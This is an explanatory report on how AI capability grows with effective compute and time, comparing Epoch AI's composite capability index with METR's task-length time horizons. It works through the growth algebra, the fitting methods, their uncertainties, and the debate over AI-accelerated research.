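# How AI capability grows with effective compute and with time

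## The quantities being compared and the shapes a growth curve can take

AI capability means how well AI systems do tasks, and researchers track its growth in two main ways. One combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The other measures the length of task a model can finish, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models' scores have risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, though faster since late 2024, while the length of task they can finish has doubled every few months. On a chart, the scores form a roughly straight line and the task lengths curve sharply upward, though both describe largely the same models over the same years. Both depend on a third quantity, effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the quality of its developers' methods.

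People disagree about where this leads, and more sharply now that AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. Better AI could speed up the research that improves AI, making growth self-reinforcing. Or each step could be so much harder than the last that the added difficulty cancels out the extra help. People on both sides use the words "linear" and "exponential" freely, often to mean different things.

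### Scores, task lengths and effective compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model earns a percentage score. It is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between weak models that all score near zero or strong models that all score near 100%. A composite capability index addresses this by combining benchmarks of differing difficulty into one score per model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to score 179 models. They compare the result to chess ratings, which can be given to puzzles as well as players.

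The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and a statistical fit places every other model relative to those two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a ten-point gain is meant to be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110.

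The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure uses units of time, which people already understand, unlike index points. The evaluator METR introduced it and applies it mainly to software tasks. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from that result.

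Effective compute needs a little more care, because one of its two parts is invisible. The definition is

E = C × A

where C is physical training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Better methods count as if they were more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up case that shows how a company might measure A. In 2025 it trains a model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains another with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer methods. The company knows how its 2025 methods improve with scale, so it can work out how many operations those older methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. Say the answer is 10^26. The new methods did the same job with less than a third of the compute, so they are worth a compute multiplier of a little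 over 3. Physical compute tripled, efficiency slightly more than tripled, and effective compute rose tenfold.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4 times a year over the past decade, and they cite estimates of 3 to 6 times a year for efficiency. For effective compute, the product of the two, they use 10 times a year, which they call conservative. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15 times a year. The efficiency estimates are less certain than the compute figure. Epoch AI warns that some of them could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

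### Why both axes need a name

"Linear" describes a relation between two quantities, and much confusion comes from naming only one of them.

If a developer's best model gains 15 index points a year while its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a plot of the score against the date is a straight line. A plot against effective compute flattens sharply, because if the developer starts with 1 unit, the first 15 points take 11 more units and the next 15 take another 132. The line is straight again on a plot against the logarithm of effective compute, where each multiplication by the same factor takes up the same width. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 15 points a year means three doublings, so the horizon grows eightfold a year and its plot against the date curves steeply upward.

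All four plots show the same AI, so one reader can correctly see steep diminishing returns in the flattening curve while another correctly sees exponential progress in the horizon plot.

The link between score and horizon in this example has some support. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. This is a good fit for a past range of models, but it does not settle which scale is the better measure of capability, or whether either is a good one. Genewein and colleagues also leave the matter open. Exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in ability if each further step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, but exponential growth if ability is proportional to effective compute. They write that continued scaling may bring "linear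 or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between".

### The straight line, and what can bend it

Suppose that the index really does rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. Then

S = a + b ln E

where S is the index score and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a only sets the zero of the scale. The constant b is the number of points that a developer gains per e-fold, meaning each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72.

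Ho and colleagues write the same relation in a different form. They express capability as k log F plus an intercept, where F is physical training compute and k corresponds to b. Better methods raise the intercept. The two forms are equivalent because raising the intercept by Δ has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(Δ/k). On their capability scale, they estimate that k is 0.168 and that the intercept rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. These estimates imply that efficiency grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, with a range of 1 to 50 across model families.

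Now let compute and efficiency each grow exponentially, at the constant rates g_C and g_A:

C = C₀ exp(g_C t) and A = A₀ exp(g_A t)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

S = a + b ln(C₀A₀) + b(g_C + g_A) t

Every term before the last is constant, so the index rises in a straight line over calendar time, with slope b(g_C + g_A). Exponential growth in the inputs should therefore produce a steady climb in the index, and such a climb is not by itself evidence that progress is slowing.

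By the same algebra, the index can bend upward only if g_C, g_A or b rises. A rise in b means that each e-fold of effective compute adds more points. The constant a does not change, because any technique that raises the score at a given amount of compute counts as efficiency by definition. AI systems that help with AI research therefore act mainly through g_A, the growth rate of efficiency. They have to raise that rate to bend the index upward. A single discovery that triples A, after which efficiency grows at its old rate, raises the line by b ln 3 points but does not change its slope.

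Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 3, and b is 6 points per e-fold. Then g_C is ln 4, or 1.39, and g_A is ln 3, or 1.10, so the index gains 6 × (1.39 + 1.10), or about 15 points a year. If AI assistance then doubles the growth rate of efficiency, A grows by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3, and the index gains 6 × (1.39 + 2.20), or about 21.5 points a year. The index rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before because compute, which supplied more than half of the original growth, is still growing at the same rate.

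Doubling the pace of the index takes much more. With compute growth fixed, g_A has to rise by a factor of 2 + g_C/g_A, which is always greater than 2. In the example, the factor is about 3.3, and efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year. Cotra (2026) makes the same argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and gets a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. The formula gives 3 if efficiency and compute grow equally fast, and 2.5 if efficiency's growth rate is twice that of compute.

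The example's 15 points a year is close to the recent trend. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The breakdown of the 15 into points per e-fold and growth in effective compute is much less certain. A rough conversion of Ho and colleagues' k, based on the ECI's 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, gives 4 to 5 points per e-fold instead of the example's 6. With their sixfold annual growth in efficiency and a fourfold annual growth in compute, the index gains 13 to 16 points a year, much the same as before. The index's trend line determines only the product b(g_C + g_A), but any forecast also depends on the breakdown. On these second numbers, doubling the growth rate of efficiency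 makes the index rise nearly 1.6 times as fast.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially if it grows by the same factor each year, so that its doubling time stays constant. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case, in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. The numbers below are invented, and each row starts at 1.

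| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 a year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential (doubles every year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Superexponential (one doubling in the first year, two in the second, and so on) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic (5 divided by the years left until year 5) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no finite value |

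The hyperbolic row trails even the linear row for the first three years. But its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so it grows without limit as year 5 approaches. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where the popular phrase "the Singularity" comes from. No physical process reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to reduce the growth rate well before that point and turn the curve into an S, though nobody knows at what level of capability this would happen.

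These names also describe the growth of a particular quantity, not "AI progress" in general. For an index, the natural question is whether growth is superlinear, meaning more points in each successive year. For a time horizon, it is whether growth is superexponential. The two questions are equivalent if each doubling of the horizon continues to correspond to the same number of index points. At 5 points per doubling, the illustrative speed-up from 15 to 21.5 points a year shortens the horizon's doubling time from 4 months to about 2.8. The labels can still mislead, because they depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits an exponential curve to the logarithm of the horizon as one of its candidates, which is an exponential of an exponential when the horizon is measured in minutes or hours.

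In the worked example, efficiency growth doubles and then stays at its new rate, so the index follows a straight line that gets steeper once, at a date called a trend break. The index would keep curving upward, gaining more points each year than the year before, only if g_A (or g_C, or b) kept rising.

### Four positions

Ho and colleagues hold that capability, as measured by a composite index, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has risen roughly linearly with time.

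METR's researchers measure capability by task length, or horizon, and find exponential growth. Whitfill and colleagues build on this by modelling the horizon as a power of effective compute, E, so its logarithm, like the index, is linear in ln E. They assume that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits the search for better methods. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

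A third group expects a feedback loop. Once AI systems do the research, better systems raise g_A, which brings still better systems. Growth then speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips, if the returns to research effort outpace the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson make this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the process is already visible at Anthropic, where METR found that progress on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, had roughly doubled in pace.

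Others expect growth to stay steady or slow down. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself.

The arithmetic above shows that the same models can follow a straight line on an index while their horizon grows exponentially. Cotra and Naam, however, make incompatible claims about g_A.

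## The case that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute

To test whether capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, researchers need a measure of capability that does not assume this relationship. Ho and colleagues estimated capability from benchmark scores alone, without using the models' release dates or compute. If their estimates rise linearly with time or the logarithm of compute, that is an empirical finding, because the fit did not impose it.

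Earlier studies had also looked for this linear relationship. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) compared benchmark scores with training compute and found them moderately predictable. Scores followed a rough S-curve as compute grew, and forecasts were hardest for benchmarks on which no model had yet reached the steep part of the curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided the expense of training a new series of models at increasing scale by using existing ones. It reduced their scores on groups of benchmarks to a handful of underlying components, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within certain model families.

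### From benchmark scores to one scale

The model behind the index is short. For model m and benchmark j,

score = σ(α_j (S_m − D_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

S is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model should score 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to zero if its capability is far below that, and close to 100% if it is far above.

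Ho and colleagues began with a simpler idea, that a score rises in proportion to capability between a floor and a ceiling. The S-curve rounds off the corners where the rising line meets those limits. They also tried a version with sharp corners, which fitted about equally well.

The slope describes how quickly scores climb around 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only near 145, while WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

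Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so the method relies on models that were run on more than one. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, and model Y scores 88% and 50%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, X's capability is also 0, because it scores 50% there. Y's capability is 2, because it scores 88% there and σ(2) is 0.88. Y scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. X's 12% on the hard benchmark is consistent with this, because σ(−2) is 0.12. If a developer releases model Z and reports only a score of 88% on the hard benchmark, Z's capability is 4. Although Z was never run on the easy benchmark, it should score 98% there.

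Ho and colleagues' real data had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. The links are weakest for the newest benchmarks, which are so hard that most models score near zero. Such scores show that a benchmark is very hard but not how hard, and the researchers think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

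Some of the scores come from the models' developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias in the ECI by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

The fit then has to find one capability for each model, and one difficulty and one slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues start all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. A standard least-squares routine adjusts them together to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on large values, called regularisation. The penalty matters most for extreme cases, such as a model with only perfect scores. No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so without the penalty that model's estimated capability could rise without limit.

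The capability scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if 5 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved. The paper therefore sets WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark from 2019, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Switching between these scales is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a trend that is a straight line on one is also a straight line on the other. Equal steps on either scale may still not be equal gains in ability.

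### How well one number does

On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight line describes the trend fairly well, though the main analysis covers only models from 2023 onward and the trend may have steepened in 2024.

The result does not depend much on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median trend was 0.54 units a year. They also checked whether developers were inflating the index by optimising for well-known tests. Capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from benchmarks they don't report, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

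A single number can't capture everything about a model's capability. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Several Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. But for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounts for 81% of the variation on average, which seems good for a method that gives each model one number.

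Using an S-curve makes the later finding about compute a little less independent than it first appears. Ho and colleagues chose that shape partly because earlier work, including Owen's, had found rough S-curves in scores as compute grew. If scores on a benchmark follow this S-curve against the logarithm of compute, and the same S-curve converts scores into capability, then capability on that benchmark must be linear in the logarithm of compute. The straight line therefore partly restates the earlier finding. The fit adds evidence that one capability value per model works across dozens of benchmarks at once, including many that did not exist when the older models came out.

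### Capability against training compute

Ho and colleagues plot capability against the logarithm of training compute for all models with compute estimates, and see a roughly linear rise from about 10^23 operations to more than 10^26. But newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the plot can't show how much compute contributes by itself.

A cleaner test holds the methods fixed. Developers often train a family of models with the same algorithms and data but at different sizes, and within a family the differences in capability should come mostly from compute. For each family, the researchers fit

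S = k ln F + q

where F is again physical training compute, and the intercept q stands for the quality of the methods. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models in each. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

At the average slope, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance with compute alone would take about 500 times as much. This multiple is very sensitive to the slope, k. It would be about 190 at LLaMA 2's slope and more than 6,000 at LLaMA 3.1's.

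Three families are a small sample, and each covers a limited range. LLaMA models run from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), LLaMA 2 from 7 to 70 billion and LLaMA 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If the models within a family trained on similar amounts of text, compute varies about tenfold in the two older families and about fiftyfold in LLaMA 3.1.

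The lines can be seen roughly in the ECI. These are the scores Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026, with the average gain per doubling of model size calculated from them.

| Family | ECI score by size (billions of parameters) | Points per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7: 96.0; 13: 99.9; 33: 106.9; 65: 109.7 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7: 98.4; 13: 105.6; 34: 104.6; 70: 113.6 | 4.6 |
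| LLaMA 3.1 | 8: 115.4; 70: 125.5; 405: 129.0 | 2.4 |

Bigger models generally do better, but the gains are uneven. The 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model scores slightly below the 13-billion-parameter one. In LLaMA 3.1, the gain per doubling drops from 3.2 points between the two smaller models to 1.4 between the two larger ones, which is consistent with diminishing returns even on a logarithmic axis.

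The scores are too uncertain to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. A straight line from the smallest LLaMA 3.1 model to the largest passes 2.6 points below the middle model's score, which has a 90% interval of 120 to 127. I would therefore not put much weight on the claim that the relation is exactly linear, rather than close to linear over a tenfold or fiftyfold range.

Moving from physical to effective compute adds no further evidence, because the linear relationship then follows from the definition. For a given k, effective compute E is defined as F exp(q/k), so k ln E = k ln F + q = S. Every model therefore lies exactly on the line, whatever its score. The claim about effective compute has content only if k stays the same as methods improve and models grow.

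The three slopes are nearly all the direct evidence on that point, and one is well below the others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might raise k as well as q. If so, an innovation would save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and effective compute would have no single growth rate. They did not have enough data to test this.

### From the slope to a sixfold saving

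Ho and colleagues used k to calculate how fast methods improve. They subtracted k ln F from the capability of the most capable models over time, which left q, the part that compute does not explain. They excluded distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, because the compute for their own training understates what went into them. Among the remaining models, q rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability can therefore let k ln F fall by 0.297. With k at 0.168, that means dividing compute by exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), the factor of about 6 given earlier.

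This estimate is much more sensitive to k than it looks, because k affects it twice. With a lower slope k, extra compute accounts for less of the observed progress, so q accounts for more. Each unit of q is also equivalent to more compute. The separate results for the three families show the effect.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in q | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
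| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The overall range of 1 to 50 times comes from here. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which is far above most earlier estimates. Distilling the smaller models from the largest could explain it, by making them unusually good for their compute and flattening the slope, but as far as the researchers know, Meta didn't do this. They therefore had no strong reason to leave the family out.

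They tried several other routes to the same quantity:

- Estimating k from all models together gives a slope of 0.22 and a saving of 2.7 times a year. This probably understates progress in methods, because the steeper slope credits compute with some of the gains that better methods brought.
- Following the models with the best methods for their time, as measured by q, instead of the most capable models gives about 9 times a year.
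- A regression of capability on compute and release date together gives about 20 times a year. Compute and methods improved side by side, so a regression has trouble telling them apart.
- Looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

The direct comparison can be badly misleading, even though it sounds the most natural. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. The difference in compute came from the two companies' different choices. Treating it as a month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

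All the central estimates are well above 1, so methods seem to have improved substantially. A value of 6 is a reasonable middle estimate, but it rests mainly on slopes fitted to twelve models from one company. None of the three model families consists of reasoning models, which have driven frontier progress since late 2024, so applying these slopes to recent progress also assumes that they hold for reasoning models.

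Forecasts extend the line furthest beyond the range in which it has been tested. Ho and colleagues make what they call a naive forecast by extending the trend of 0.55 units a year for three years, which adds 1.65 units by October 2028. At the average slope, that requires effective compute to grow by a factor of exp(1.65/0.168), or about 18,000. The tests with fixed methods cover factors of about 10 to 50. The line could well continue, since the frontier has stayed near it while both compute and methods changed a great deal. But a forecast that it will continue relies mainly on the historical trend, with limited support from the LLaMA results.

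### The Bayesian index and the problem of perfect scores

The ECI began as a rescaled version of the paper's method and now combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers were among the authors, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent Epoch AI product.

In late 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit, which found the single best set of values, with a Bayesian one that estimates a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is now the average of its capability distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The older version got its intervals by refitting the index to many resampled versions of the data. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty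 estimates and to compare models directly.

The S-curve and the two anchor models stayed the same, and Epoch AI still uses no information about dates, developers or compute. But the new fit treats errors differently. Least squares gave a five-point miss the same weight whether the expected score was 50% or 98%. Now each benchmark has its own level of noise, which shrinks as the expected score nears the floor or the ceiling. If a benchmark's scores typically stray by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they stray by only about 3 when it is 98%. Flat priors on capabilities and difficulties also replace the old penalty on large values, so the fit starts with no preference between values across a wide range.

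This method models scores with a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI clips the scores before fitting, changing every 100% to 99.9% and every 0% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on the limit chosen.

Taken at face value, a score p on the S-curve puts a model ln(p/(1 − p))/α points above the benchmark's difficulty. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that is 22 points for a score of 99%, 33 for 99.9% and 44 for 99.99%. A model that answers every question correctly could be at any of these levels, so the level it is assigned depends on the clipping rule.

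In practice, the noise in the new fit reduces the effect considerably. For example, for a single score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a typical noise level (0.1 in Epoch AI's notation), the best-fitting capability is about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the limit is 99%, 21 points if it is 99.9% and 23 points if it is 99.99%. The model's other scores would shrink the difference further. Even so, the choice between 99% and 99.9%, which is unrelated to what the model can do, makes a difference of four points here, more than three months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

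Scores near the ceiling already carry little information, and clipping makes this worse. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

Epoch AI does not appear to have replied publicly to Tim H. Its rules do prevent perfect scores from determining a model's position alone, because a model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where clipping has no effect. But if a model qualifies, its perfect scores still affect the estimate.

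The concern for the straight-line claim is mainly about the newest models, which are the most likely to have perfect scores on older benchmarks. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points, more than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A change in the clipping limit that moved only the top scores by a few points would tilt the end of the trend line and could make steady progress look like a speed-up or a slowdown. Anyone who fits a trend should therefore take all the scores from one version of the index and check that the slope stays about the same with a different clipping limit.

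## The case that capability grows exponentially when measured by task length

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. METR's time horizon instead measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### From timed experts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast. Software scores every task.

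METR first timed people doing the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Outside the set of very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

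AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure.

For each model, they fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(α (ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length in human time and σ is the same S-curve that the Epoch index uses. The fit chooses h and α for each model. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

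Suppose h is two hours and α is 0.86. The model should then succeed in 80% of attempts at 24-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

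The hours are also those that a skilled person new to the project would need. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, and a horizon measured in maintainers' hours would have been much shorter.

### The doubling time, version by version

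GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the growth rate, though it greatly changes the length of the horizon.

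Like the Epoch index, the fit uses no release dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding, as Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the models released up to March 2025, and both did much worse than the exponential. An S-curve is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential, but METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where one would level off.

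In a follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the measure to kinds of work beyond its own tasks and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons were very different.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others, often because the originals were confusing or had faulty scoring. The table compares the two suites, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

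| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with human timings | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period match partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates.

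The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days comes largely from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two years later, the old tasks give about 5.1 doublings and the new ones about 6.5. METR thinks the new suite is better, but that its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

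In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for each later starting date. Because the periods overlap, either a steady decline in the doubling time or a single drop around 2024 would produce this pattern. METR gives no confidence interval for the figures since 2024, which are based on the fewest models.

By early 2026 the suite was also running out of hard tasks. A model that solves nearly all of them would drop to 50% success only near or beyond the longest tasks, so the fitted curve has to extrapolate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that already seemed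 much too low.

In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Before the next model, Claude Mythos 5, was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on its ability. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

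METR responded with a second task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. The new doubling time lies between the two estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 and 89 days. The tasks differ too much for the new figure to show a slowdown since January, but it doesn't continue the apparent fall in doubling times either. It does support the view that horizons now double in about half the seven months METR first reported.

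### What errors in the human times would change

All these figures depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people, which are often rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty.

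Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the line on a logarithmic plot moves up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope changes only if this factor differs between short and long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues probably encountered such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing problems in existing software. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code, so they may understate how long an outsider would need, especially on easier tasks. That would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and make growth look too fast.

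ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and METR has understated growth. The missing timings for long tasks could make the growth estimate too high or too low. If, for illustration, overestimated task lengths made Claude Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as it should be, there would be 5.5 doublings since the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead of 6.5, and the average doubling time would be about 18% longer. Growth would be noticeably slower, but still fast and exponential.

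Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, fitted it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

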